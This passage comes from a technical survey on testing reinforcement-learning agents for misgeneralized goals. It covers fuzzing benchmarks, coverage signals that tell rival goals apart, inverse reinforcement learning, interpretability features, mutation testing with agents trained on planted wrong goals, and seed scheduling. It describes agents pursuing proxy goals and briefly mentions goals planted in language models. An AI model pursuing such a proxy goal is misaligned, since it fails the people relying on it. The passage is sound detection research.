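| G-Model | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.92%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.33%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.81%) |

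MDPFuzz came first on all three tasks in the benchmark, but the version tested probably didn't use coverage. Kang and colleagues say they used an "updated version" because the replication found that a simpler fuzzer often does better. They describe this updated version's guidance as lightweight and driven by sensitivity, which is how much the return changes when the start changes slightly. They never state outright that they turned coverage off, and the replication's own software can run either way, according to its download page on PyPI, *Replicate of MDPFuzz*. So the result is at best weak evidence for coverage, and more likely a second success for the version without it.

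MDPFuzz found more crashes than random testing because a larger share of its tests produced crashes. Kang and colleagues attribute much of this lead to MDPFuzz's speed, but random testing was faster. In BipedalWalker, for example, random testing completed about 445,000 tests and MDPFuzz about 359,000. MDPFuzz's lead in CARLA is uncertain because the number of crashes varied widely between repetitions.

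Random testing came second on two tasks and fourth on CARLA, ahead of several much more elaborate methods. It did so well partly because failures were common. Even the most reliable of the three agents failed on about 1% of random starts. It also helped that the search space in MountainCar was small, since the methods varied only the car's starting position. But if only one CARLA start in 100,000 exposed a wrong goal, random testing at the benchmark's rate of 2,377 tests per 12 hours would take about three weeks on average to find the first.

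CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz depend most directly on novelty, and they found few crashes. The percentage of tests that crashed is a fairer measure than the total, because both methods discard seeds quickly and ran out of things to try in MountainCar and BipedalWalker well before the 12 hours were up. Both had a higher crash rate than testing from random starts in MountainCar, but a lower one in BipedalWalker and CARLA, the two harder tasks.

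### Many crashes or many kinds of crash

A fuzzer can raise its crash count by finding the same failure repeatedly, so Kang and colleagues also grouped the crashes into clusters, once by their starting conditions and once by the agent's behaviour. In BipedalWalker, the robot fell forwards at low speed in two crashes from one cluster and toppled backwards in two from another. The table gives the average number of clusters for the two more complex tasks.

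| Method | BipedalWalker: starts | BipedalWalker: behaviours | CARLA: starts | CARLA: behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

The methods rank very differently from before. MDPFuzz's 291 crashes in CARLA fell into only two clusters of behaviour, while SeqDivFuzz's 77 fell into more than eight. No method led on every measure, and random testing was again competitive, finding nearly as many kinds of behaviour in BipedalWalker as the best method.

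Varied starts didn't guarantee varied failures. In BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz's crashes came from eight clusters of starts but showed only two clusters of behaviour. The paper's text describes the eight as behaviours, but its table lists them under starts. A search that keeps levels because they look different could therefore collect many that expose the same fault. Variety in behaviour is more useful for finding wrong goals, since a single proxy goal can cause failures in thousands of different-looking mazes.

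These scores are rough. The measure used to choose the number of clusters needs at least two, so a score of 2.0 probably means that no variety was detected rather than that there were exactly two kinds. Every method scored 2.0 for behaviour in MountainCar. The methods also found very different numbers of crashes, which can affect the number of clusters.

The starting states from which different methods produced crashes hardly overlapped, so each method missed many that the others found. Kang and colleagues recommend pairing a method that finds many crashes, such as MDPFuzz, with one that seeks variety, such as QDFuzz. Novelty would then guide only part of the search.

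Another approach is to use coverage to decide where to test, independently of the agent's own behaviour. Tappler and colleagues did this for agents that play Super Mario Bros., in four steps:

1. A search algorithm finds one sequence of actions that completes the level.
2. A fuzzer varies that sequence, aiming for runs that earn high rewards and reach many different states.
3. The tester places the agent in states along these runs and lets it continue from there.
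4. The tester compares the agent's average return with what the fuzzer's runs earned from the same states.

The fuzzer's runs determine which states the test includes, so the agent can't limit this kind of coverage by always taking the same route. The runs also provide a return that doesn't come from the agent, which the max-latest estimate of regret lacks when a tester audits a finished agent. But the agent might never reach a state halfway through a run on its own, so a failure there may not matter in use.

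### Novelty in training

Variety is also valuable for training an agent to cope with unfamiliar levels. Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the BipedalWalker agent on crashes from each method and then running all six methods again. Every fine-tuning run used 10,000 steps from crashes and 90,000 from ordinary runs.

SeqDivFuzz had found by far the fewest crashes, but fine-tuning on them was the only repair that reduced the number of crashes found by each of the six methods, with reductions from 2.0% to 79.5%. Novelty did not guarantee useful training data. After the agent was fine-tuned on CureFuzz's crashes, random testing found 47.8% more crashes than before. On a separate set of 1,000 random starts, SeqDivFuzz's repair left the agent's failure rate unchanged at 1.6%, while MDPFuzz's lowered it to 1.3%. The experiment suggests that varied failures can make a repair more general,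 but it covered only one task and doesn't show that they usually do.

Unsupervised environment design offers more direct support. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggested that ACCEL might need a way to encourage diversity in larger design spaces. Teoh, Li and Varakantham proposed one in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024). Like MDPFuzz, their framework, CENIE, uses Gaussian mixture models, but it fits them to the agent's actions as well as its states. A level counts as novel if it leads the agent into state-action combinations that were rare in its earlier training. The teacher chooses levels for both novelty and regret. Adding the novelty score to existing regret-based methods improved the agents' performance on unfamiliar levels across several benchmarks.

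This doesn't contradict the replication of MDPFuzz, because the two studies measured different things. Returning to the same weakness raises a count of crashes, but an agent in training soon learns to handle a weakness it meets repeatedly, and then needs something new. CENIE also treats novelty and regret as separate criteria, so a level can be novel without being one where the agent already does badly, or the reverse.

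## What could serve as a coverage signal for goals

CENIE's novelty score rises when an agent encounters unfamiliar combinations of state and action. A mouse that runs to the corner of a maze with new walls encounters many of these, but if the cheese is in that corner, the run doesn't show whether the mouse's goal is the corner or the cheese. A coverage signal for goals has to record what a run reveals about the agent's goal, which is harder than recording where the agent went.

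The earlier comparison with fuzzers suggests five requirements (the list is new here). The signal should:

1. rise when a run rules out a goal that no earlier run had ruled out
2. stay flat when a run is merely different
3. work without advance knowledge of the agent's proxy
4. reward partial progress towards a level that would expose the proxy
5. cost little compared with running the agent.

Four cases make these requirements hard to meet together:

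- The walls change but the cheese stays in the corner, so the run provides no new evidence.
- The agent is incapable, and wanders or gets stuck whatever its goal is.
- The agent is indifferent between two objects and goes to whichever is nearer.
- The agent pursues a proxy that nobody has listed.

### States and outcomes

Counting the states an agent visits takes little compute and needs no list of goals, but new walls alone can raise the count. A mouse that gets lost also covers more of the maze than one that goes straight to the corner, so the search would favour levels that confuse the mouse. Even for finding crashes, the overhead of MDPFuzz's state-based score usually outweighed its benefit.

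A more useful record lists where each run ended and what else the agent could have reached. The search would keep a level that produced a new entry, such as "stopped in the corner while the cheese was elsewhere", but not a level that differed only in its walls.

But an agent can reach an object without aiming for it. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested agents in 5 × 5 mazes with a limit of 500 steps. An agent that moved at random usually reached one of the objects within that limit, but it took 96 steps on average, while a trained agent took 4. The record should therefore include how directly the agent reached the object. The study plots agents' preferences against their capabilities for much the same reason.

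Different goals can also lead to the same outcome. If a mouse stops in a corner that has a lamp in it, the outcome doesn't show whether the mouse wanted the corner or the lamp.

### Pairs of rival goals

Imagine a mouse whose training mazes always had the cheese on a dish, under a lamp, in the top-left corner. Its behaviour fits at least four goals: reaching the cheese, the dish, the lamp or the corner. Four goals make 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs, so a tester could measure coverage by how many of the six pairs the search has told apart. (This measure and its example are new here.)

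A level *separates* two goals if no behaviour is close to the best for both. This is stricter than the definition of a distinguishing level, which requires only that at least one of the best behaviours for the proxy be clearly worse for the true goal. If a run ends as soon as the mouse reaches any of the four things, and none of them lies on the way to another, then a level separates two of the goals when the corresponding things are in different places.

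| Level | In the corner | Elsewhere | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cheese, dish, lamp | Nothing | 0 |
| B | The same, with new walls | Nothing | 0 |
| C | Nothing | Cheese, dish and lamp together | 3: corner–cheese, corner–dish, corner–lamp |
| D | Lamp | Cheese and dish together | 4: corner–cheese, corner–dish, lamp–cheese, lamp–dish |
| E | Dish | Cheese and lamp together | 4: corner–cheese, corner–lamp, dish–cheese, dish–lamp |
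| F | Nothing | Cheese, dish and lamp, all apart | 6 |

Levels D and E together separate all six pairs, although each offers the mouse only two destinations. If a search already has level D, adding E separates two more pairs, while adding C separates only one more. Similarly, a fuzzer keeps an input that triggers jumps its other inputs don't.

These counts describe what a level could show, but what a run actually shows depends on the agent's behavior. If the mouse goes straight to the corner in level D, the run is consistent with the corner and the lamp as goals and counts against the cheese and the dish, so the search can credit all four pairs. If the mouse wanders until time runs out, the search should credit none. Repeating the level reduces the risk of mistaking a random choice for a goal. A mouse that chose between the two places by tossing a coin would have a 1 in 16 chance of picking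 the same place in all of five runs, and a 1 in 512 chance in all of ten.

After that run in level D, only the corner and the lamp still fit the mouse's behavior. Distinguishing the cheese from the dish no longer matters, because the mouse has shown that it wants neither. When auditing one agent, the search should therefore count only pairs in which both goals still fit. That number falls from six to one after level D, and to zero once the mouse chooses the corner again in level E. A tester building levels for agents that don't exist yet should count all six pairs, since those agents could have any of the goals.

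Pair counting also gives some credit for partial progress. Suppose the search moves the lamp, then the dish, then the cheese, each to a place of its own. The number of separated pairs goes from 0 to 3 to 5 to 6. If the mouse seeks the corner, regret would give no credit for the first two moves, because they leave the cheese there. The search could have exposed this mouse at once by moving the cheese first, so credit for intermediate steps matters only where several changes are needed together. Pair counting still gives no credit for getting closer to separating a single pair, such as by moving the cheese one square along the mouse's route.

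Ruling goals out one run at a time assumes that the agent has one goal everywhere, which was not true of the agent studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). Langosco and colleagues had trained it with the cheese near the top-right corner, and it went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the two at some square, a simple statistical model using three distances predicted the choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps to reach it.

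A tester who tried three of those mazes at random would have had about a 36% chance of seeing the agent reach the cheese in all three (0.714³, if the outcomes are independent). One run should therefore count as evidence only about similar levels, and the list of rival goals should include mixed ones such as "the cheese if it is near, otherwise the corner".

The list of goals also has to allow for indifference. A mouse that likes cheese and dishes equally will go to whichever is nearer, so its runs will count against the cheese in some levels and against the dish in others until no goal is left. Listing "cheese or dish" as a separate goal fixes this. Including every such combination of the four things gives 15 goals and 105 pairs of goals, and the search would then have to vary distances as well as positions.

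### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. The candidates are usually all reward functions of some general form, rather than a short list of goals. According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), most early work used behaviour from one fixed environment and aimed to reproduce that behaviour in the same environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the observer choose the environments. One of its motivating examples is a psychologist who rearranges a maze to find out what a mouse wants.

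They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity is harmless because it covers changes that never affect behaviour, such as doubling every reward. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when two reward functions both explain the behaviour so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment. In their example, an agent that always takes the shortest route to square x may value only x, or may also value square y a little. A maze in which x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4 can distinguish the two, because an agent that also values y would go to y.

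An observer who could build any environment would need very few to estimate how much an agent values each square. In a single experiment, the observer can divide the squares into pairs and let the agent choose within each pair. If only the chosen squares advance to the next round, about seven rounds find the most valued of 100 squares, and a similar process finds the least valued. In each later experiment, the observer gives the agent a choice on every remaining square between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best square or the worst. By adjusting the odds, the observer halves the uncertainty about each square's value with every experiment.

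Real testers can't build every environment, so Amin and Singh also studied an observer who can only move walls. Their greedy rule picks the maze that would eliminate the most reward functions if the agent responded in the least informative way. They tried it on 10 × 10 grids in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's estimated value averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random. With a single maze, the error stayed above 5 even for the best of the many mazes and settings they tried.

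The greedy rule is close to counting rival goals, but it measures the volume of reward functions not yet ruled out. It succeeded with walls because Amin and Singh attached rewards to squares, and walls can make one square easier to reach than another. New walls did not separate the mouse's four possible goals in level B because all four share a square. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) states the general principle that an environment can reveal only those rewards whose features differ between paths the agent could take there.

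Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by regret. Their method keeps a probability distribution P over reward functions and picks the environment T that solves

max over T of [ min over π of E( best return in T under R − return of π in T under R ) ]

where E averages over reward functions R drawn from P. In words, it looks for the environment where even the best policy for the current beliefs would be expected to lose the most by not knowing the true reward. In one example, an expert walks to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. Watching the expert in one maze for ever would reveal only one of the goals. After three mazes chosen by this rule, the method had located all three goals and most of the lava.

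In these studies the learner is meant to adopt the expert's reward, whereas a tester suspects that the agent's reward is wrong. The inference is the same, but expert demonstrations are harder to collect than an agent's runs, so an elaborate rule for choosing levels may not be worth the computation in an audit. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of planning problems the earlier method must solve in each round grows with the number of available environments multiplied by the number of rounds so far.

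Their own rule reuses calculations that the inference needs anyway. It estimates how sensitive the best behaviour in each environment is to changes in the reward, then picks the environment where that behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward with the weakest evidence so far. With 100 random mazes to choose from, one version of the rule did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100 demonstrations. The choice of environment made no difference when every environment revealed the same things about the reward.

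The rule often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In an open layout with nothing to gain, the expert in the model moves at random, which shows that the squares it can reach are equally valuable to it. A signal for goals differs from regret in how it treats mazes with blocked goals. If a tester walls off the cheese, every policy has zero regret, so ACCEL would discard the maze. But a corner-seeking mouse would still run to the corner, which would be a clue to its goal. The clue is weaker than it would be for an ideal agent, because a mouse that has always had cheese within reach may behave oddly without it.

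### What behaviour can't identify

Some differences between rewards don't show in a given environment however long the tester watches. The best-known come from *potential shaping*, which assigns every square s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. If Φ is zero where the run ends, the discounted additions sum to −Φ at the starting square. The agent can't change its starting square, so its best behaviour stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour in a fixed environment identifies the reward only up to such changes. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behaviour reveals nothing about rewards in places the policy never visits.

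A tester who only wants to predict where the mouse will go can often ignore this. But a reward inferred in one set of levels may give wrong predictions in another. Villin and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss from using an inferred reward to guide behaviour in an environment outside the set. More demonstrations shrink one part of this limit, but not the part that depends on aspects of the reward that no environment in the set can reveal. So if a level editor can't produce a level that separates two goals, more demonstrations in its levels won't separate them either.

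Amin and Singh point out another problem: no experiment can rule out that an agent doesn't care about anything, because a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal. In practice, though, an agent that takes the direct route to the same object in hundreds of levels is very unlikely to be indifferent.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) raises a deeper difficulty, which bears on the incapable agent. In the paper's model, a planner p turns a reward R into a policy p(R), and the observer knows only the policy. A mouse that keeps ending up in dead ends may like dead ends and plan well, or like cheese and plan badly. It may even hate dead ends and always choose the worst action. With a suitable planner, any reward function fits the behaviour, and observing the agent in more environments doesn't help. Preferring simple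 explanations doesn't help either, because some of the simplest are useless, such as a reward for doing whatever the agent does.

Armstrong and Mindermann, writing about inferring human preferences, conclude that the observer has to assume something about the planner. The tester of a trained agent has good grounds for such an assumption. Training records show how well the mouse navigates ordinary mazes, and putting the cheese back in the corner shows whether it can navigate this one. The tester still has to assume that the mouse plans equally well after the cheese moves. The list of rival goals should also leave out any "goal" that merely restates the agent's behaviour, since no test could rule it out and it would predict nothing.

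### Goals missing from the list

The main objection to counting pairs of rival goals is that the agent's real goal may not be on the tester's list. Sometimes the omission will be obvious, as when a mouse repeatedly goes straight to a place that none of the listed goals explains.

The omission is harder to notice when the real goal coincides with a listed one in every level. Suppose the mouse likes anything yellow and the lamp is the only yellow object. The search could separate all six pairs, and we would wrongly conclude that the mouse wants the lamp. It would take a level with a second yellow object to show the mistake. Similarly, full code coverage doesn't reveal a check that the programmer forgot to write.

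One reply is to generate a much longer list of candidate goals. In experiments by Langosco and colleagues, agents confused an object with its usual place, a colour with a shape, and keys with the chests they open, so a program could create a candidate goal for every object, place, colour, shape and resource in a level's description. Twenty such features give 20 goals and 190 pairs. Adding goals of the form "seek this if it is near, otherwise that" gives another 20 × 19 = 380, for a total of 400 goals and 79,800 pairs.

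The number of levels needed can grow much more slowly than the number of candidate goals. A level with two destinations can at best halve the number of goals that still fit the agent's behaviour, so 20 goals need at least 5 levels and 400 need at least 9. A real search would need more levels, because they seldom split the goals evenly, and would have to run each one repeatedly. The tester also has to work out the best behaviour for every candidate goal in every level. This takes a shortest-path calculation in a small maze, but could take a separate training run per goal in a complicated simulator.

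Another reply is to let people mark what matters without naming a goal, as the fuzzer IJON does for software. *AIJon* (Vadayath, Wang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a small program in which the input steers a player through a maze to a bug. An ordinary coverage-guided fuzzer soon runs the code for all four moves and for bumping into a wall. After that, a player one step from the bug produces the same coverage as one at the start. With IJON, a person adds a line of code that reports the player's coordinates, and the fuzzer then treats every new position as progress.

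For a goal search, the tester could report which object the mouse reached first and which others it passed by. Reporting the mouse's position would only count states again. IJON also has an annotation that makes the fuzzer keep inputs that raise a number to a new maximum. If that number were the distance between the cheese and the corner, the search would keep a level with the cheese one square from the corner, then one with it two squares away, and so on. This gives partial credit, which pair counting does not, and a program could do the same for every pair of objects without running the agent.

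However, annotations don't always help. Vadayath and colleagues used language models to write them for the known bugs in the Magma benchmark. The annotated fuzzer was faster than AFL++ on 16 bugs and slower on 18. Annotations by human experts gave similar results, so the mixed performance wasn't due to using models. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the fuzzer solved 18 of 28 levels with the models' annotations and 18 with those of IJON's creators.

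The extra signal sometimes kept the fuzzer returning to the same place for too long. In one case, the fuzzer reached the location of a bug 4 million times before triggering it. By the end of 24 hours it had reached that location almost 64 million times, though there was nothing more to find there. Counting only pairs of goals that both still fit the agent's behaviour would avoid this waste, because a pair would stop counting once the behaviour had ruled out at least one of its goals.

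### Ranking a population of agents

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to recognize new kinds of level without a list of goals. The original POET measured a level's novelty by features its designers had picked, such as the height of stumps in an obstacle course. The enhanced version instead ranks many agents on each level and compares the rankings, on the reasoning that a new challenge should distinguish between agents in a new way. For example, a robot that walks with one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last there, but it may come first on ground with high stumps.

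Their method scores a level in four steps:

1. Run every current and archived agent in the level.
2. Clip very low and very high scores to fixed limits, because they indicate only that an agent failed outright or is already competent.
3. Replace the scores with ranks, scaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5.
4. Measure the distance between this list of ranks and those of other levels. The level's novelty is its average distance to the five nearest.

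In obstacle courses, this produced levels as varied and difficult as the hand-picked features did, but took 82.4% more computation. All the robots had the same task of moving quickly to the right, so the rankings reflected differences in skill. New walls in a maze could likewise change how a group of mice rank if some were better than others at long detours.

To make the rankings reflect goals, a tester could take four mice that navigate equally well, one for each goal, and score them by whether they reach the cheese. They tie in levels A and B. In level D, the cheese and dish mice succeed and the corner and lamp mice fail, which separates the same four pairs as before. In level F, only the cheese mouse succeeds. The other three tie at zero, so the scores separate only three pairs, although the level separates all six. Recording where each mouse went would separate the other three pairs.

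A ranking could reveal a proxy that nobody had listed, if some mouse in the group had learned it. As with validation policies, the mice would need varied training so that they don't all share one proxy. Every mouse has to be run in every level, so a group of 20 takes 20 times as many runs as testing one agent.

### Signals inside the network

Tests of behaviour can only show what an agent does, so one might look for its goal inside the network. Mini and colleagues found part of a maze agent's goal this way. About halfway through, the agent's network has 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. The researchers identified 11 channels by eye that were active at the cheese's location.

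They then tested whether these channels affected the agent's choices by running the agent in one maze while replacing the activity of the 11 channels with activity recorded in another. The agent's most likely action at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. In another test, setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze.

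Simply counting new patterns in these channels would make a poor coverage signal. The patterns change whenever the cheese moves, whether or not the agent cares. The replacement test is more promising because it measures an effect on behaviour. It might also register partial progress, since the network assigns a probability to each action and the probabilities could shift before the agent's route does. A simpler version needs no access to the network's interior. The tester moves the cheese and compares the action probabilities before and after. (Neither version has a trial as a search signal behind it.)

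The replacement test depends on knowing the right channels, and Mini and colleagues hadn't found them all. Moving the real cheese steered the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. If the known channels have no effect in some level, the agent may still be pursuing the cheese through those other parts.

*Sparse autoencoders* could make the search for such features depend less on human inspection. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognize. A fuzzer could then count features the way it counts jumps in code.

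So far, the features researchers have examined mostly concern perception, actions and success. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) looked for features that represent connections between squares of a maze. Comparing mazes with and without a connection identified these features only in some cases, partly because many features were active together, so the researchers trained decision trees to pick out the relevant ones. These features would respond to new walls, which a coverage signal for goals should ignore.

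*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared an agent's features with human-defined concepts such as the shape it had selected. Such concepts are closer to a goal, though an agent may select a shape for many reasons. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) extracted 2,048 features from 500 runs of robot policies and looked for those associated with success and failure. A robot that skilfully does the wrong thing might look successful by these features.

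### Grading signals with mutant agents

The table shows how the candidates fare on the four hard cases, judging by the arguments so far.

| Signal | New walls only | Incapable agent | Indifferent agent | Unlisted proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States visited | Rises | Rises | No indication | No indication |
| Outcomes reached | Flat | Flat if the record includes directness | Records both objects | Helps if the proxy is a recorded object or place |
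| Rival-goal pairs | Flat | Flat if only direct runs count | Needs "either object" on the list | No listed goal fits, or the wrong one does |
| Ranking of agents | May rise because of skill | May rise because of skill | Needs a similar agent in the group | Needs a similar agent in the group |
| Internal features | Rises | Probably rises | Unclear | Helps if someone can interpret the feature |

These verdicts need testing, and a suitable method from software engineering is *mutation testing*, which Inozemtseva and Holmes used to grade their Java tests. Each deliberately altered version of a program is a *mutant*, and a set of tests "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails on it. The score is the fraction of mutants killed.

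For goals, the mutants would be agents with known wrong goals. (Researchers have planted goals in language models for a similar purpose.) A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Train several mice to seek the dish, the lamp or the corner, by rewarding them for reaching it. Train others to seek the cheese, with the cheese placed at random.
2. Let each candidate signal guide a search with the same computing budget, and take the same number of levels from each. Include a set of random levels for comparison.
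3. Run all the mice on every set. Count the mutants that it exposes and the cheese-seeking mice that it wrongly flags.

Even the small example with four goals shows that this could change a tester's mind about a signal. Moving the cheese alone, and leaving the dish and lamp in the corner, separates only three pairs of goals but exposes all three mutants, because each goes to the corner and misses the cheese. Moving the dish and the lamp to separate places while the cheese stays in the corner separates five pairs but exposes only two mutants, because the corner-seeking mouse still reaches the cheese.

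Pair counting therefore rewards two things. The three pairs that include the true goal are enough to expose a wrong goal, and the other three help identify which wrong goal it is. A tester with a reliable reward function should give more weight to the pairs that include the true goal. Without one, the tester can't tell which goal is true and has more reason to count all six pairs equally.

Some mutants may be impossible to expose. If the editor can't move the dish without also moving the cheese, no level it builds will reveal a dish-seeking mouse. Software testers face the same problem with changes that don't affect a program's behaviour, and try to leave them out of the score. Here the tester should report the unexposed mutants separately, because the editor's inability to expose them is a weakness of the search.

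Planted goals may also be easier to find than natural ones. A mouse rewarded only for reaching the corner will probably seek it in every level, unlike the agent that Mini and colleagues studied. The set of mutants should therefore include agents that misgeneralized naturally. The three games built by Abdel Sadek and colleagues could supply some, because ordinary training in them reliably produced agents that pursued a known proxy when few levels distinguished it from the intended goal.

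The same set-up can measure how much an incomplete list matters. The tester removes the lamp from the list of rivals, runs the search again, and checks whether the new levels still expose the lamp-seeking mouse. If they usually do, a search guided by known rivals can also catch unknown ones. If they don't, a high score on the listed goals is weak evidence about an agent whose proxy nobody has guessed.

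## Which environments to mutate next

Once a search has stored many levels, it has to choose which one to edit next and how many edited copies to run. *Seed Scheduling in Fuzz Testing as a Markov Decision Process* (Cunha, Müller and colleagues, 2025) treats these choices as the two parts of *seed scheduling*. Fuzzing researchers call the number of mutations a seed receives its *energy*.

Choosing which environments to mutate matters most when runs are slow. In the CARLA tests by Kang and colleagues, random testing completed only one run every 18 seconds. Dividing the 12 hours equally among their 100 starting seeds would give each seed about 24 runs. If the corpus grew to 1,000 seeds, each would get two or three.

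### Rare paths and informative seeds

AFL sets a file's energy mainly by how fast the file runs and how much code it covers. It takes no account of how many earlier mutations followed the same path, so it can spend hours on paths it has already tried thousands of times. AFLFast, the fuzzer that Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury built from their Markov chain model, corrects this with a *power schedule*, a formula for energy:

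energy(i) = min( a(i)/k × 2^s(i) / f(i), M )

Here a(i) is the energy AFL would give seed i, k is a constant greater than 1, and M is an upper limit. s(i) is the number of times the fuzzer has already picked the seed, and f(i) is the number of generated files that have followed the seed's path. A seed on a rare path therefore gets more energy than one on a common path, and its energy can double each time the fuzzer returns to it.

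Doubling avoids the waste of a fixed energy in the password example, where each correct character takes 1,024 tries on average. If a seed's energy starts at 1 and doubles at every visit, the fuzzer makes 1,023 tries in ten visits (ignoring f, which would slow the growth) and can move on soon after it finds the character. In 24-hour tests, AFLFast found six vulnerabilities about seven times faster than AFL, and three more that AFL missed.

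Entropic, a schedule for the fuzzer libFuzzer, estimates how much information each seed's mutations provide. Let pᵢ be the chance that a mutation of the seed exercises feature i of the program. The seed's score is the *entropy*

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If 99% of a seed's mutations do one thing and 1% do another, its entropy H is about 0.08 bits. If the mutations do four things equally often, H is 2 bits, and the seed gets more energy. Entropic estimates these probabilities from counts and adds one to every count, so a seed that has been mutated only a few times gets a high score. It also concentrates on features that are rare across the whole search, because otherwise a seed could score well by producing a variety of familiar results.

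More elaborate scheduling doesn't necessarily help. Cunha and colleagues trained a neural network to choose AFL++'s seeds, rewarding it for the share of mutated files that did something new. In one version, the network also set each seed's energy, from 10% to 300% of the default. After eight hours on a program that extracts text from PDF files, ordinary AFL++ had covered about 4% more jumps than either version. The network's predictions of future reward were almost useless, and consulting it slowed the fuzzer. They tested only one program, but the result is a reason to compare any elaborate schedule with a simple one.

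### Sensitivity

MDPFuzz chooses seeds by *sensitivity*, which Mazouni and colleagues define as the absolute change in the agent's return after a small random change to the start:

sensitivity(s) = | return(s) − return(s + Δs) |

The chance of picking a seed is its sensitivity divided by the total sensitivity of all seeds. Measuring sensitivity takes an extra run for every seed the fuzzer keeps.

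Consider three mazes and a mouse that seeks the corner. In one, the cheese is on the mouse's route, and the random change moves it one square to the side. The mouse now misses it, so the return drops from about 0.98 to 0. In the other two, the change moves the mouse's start one square further back, and the return drops by about 0.001. The chances of selection are 99.8%, 0.1% and 0.1%. (The numbers are invented, and MDPFuzz's authors did not test it on mazes.)

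ACCEL would ignore the selected maze because its regret is zero, but its sensitivity shows that the maze is one edit from a failure. However, MDPFuzz estimates sensitivity from only one random change per seed. If that change had moved a distant wall instead, the sensitivity would have been zero, and the fuzzer would never pick the maze again under this formula. Averaging over several changes would be safer but take more runs.

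MDPFuzz also stores crash-causing starts separately and doesn't mutate them further. It therefore mutates starts near failures, whereas ACCEL mostly edits the failures themselves.

### Regret ranks and staleness

ACCEL inherits its choice of levels from prioritized level replay (PLR). Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, originally scored levels by the average size of the errors in the agent's own predictions of future reward. They reasoned that these errors are largest in levels at the limit of the agent's ability, where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Later versions score levels by estimated regret. In both cases, the chance of choosing level i is

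P(i) = (1 − ρ) × rank(i)^(−1/τ) / Σ rank(j)^(−1/τ) + ρ × age(i) / Σ age(j)

The highest-scoring level has rank 1. The *temperature* τ controls how strongly the rule favours the top ranks. A level's *staleness* is the number of episodes since the agent last played it, and ρ is the share of the probability that depends on staleness, which is included because scores become out of date as the agent learns. Jiang and colleagues also tried weighting levels in direct proportion to their scores and always choosing the top level, but both tended to do worse than using ranks. The formula remains in use, for example in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026).

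In their study of misgeneralized goals, Abdel Sadek and colleagues set τ and ρ to 0.1 and used a buffer of 4,096 levels. A temperature of 0.1 raises each rank to the power −10, so the second-ranked level gets 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024, of the first one's weight. The table gives each level's chance of selection, calculated from these settings and assuming that the buffer is full and every level has average staleness.

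| Rank | Weight relative to first | Chance from rank | Chance from staleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 89.9% | 0.0024% |
| 2 | 1/1,024 | 0.088% | 0.0024% |
| 3 | 1/59,049 | 0.0015% | 0.0024% |
| 10 | 1/10,000,000,000 | Practically 0 | 0.0024% |

If a level has average staleness and ranks third or lower, its chance of being drawn comes more from staleness than from rank. Almost all the variety in what the agent plays comes from the 10% of draws that depend on staleness. *Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) Curriculum*, the documentation for a library called Syllabus, reports a similar figure from practice, with the top-scoring task taking more than 90% of draws.

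### How batches change the result

Jiang and colleagues' algorithm draws one level per episode, then immediately updates its score and resets its staleness. If the agent improves, another level takes the top rank. Software that runs many environments in parallel, such as the library described in *JaxUED* (2024), draws levels in batches. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran 256 environments at once, and the formula's effect on such a batch depends on whether the same level can appear in it more than once.

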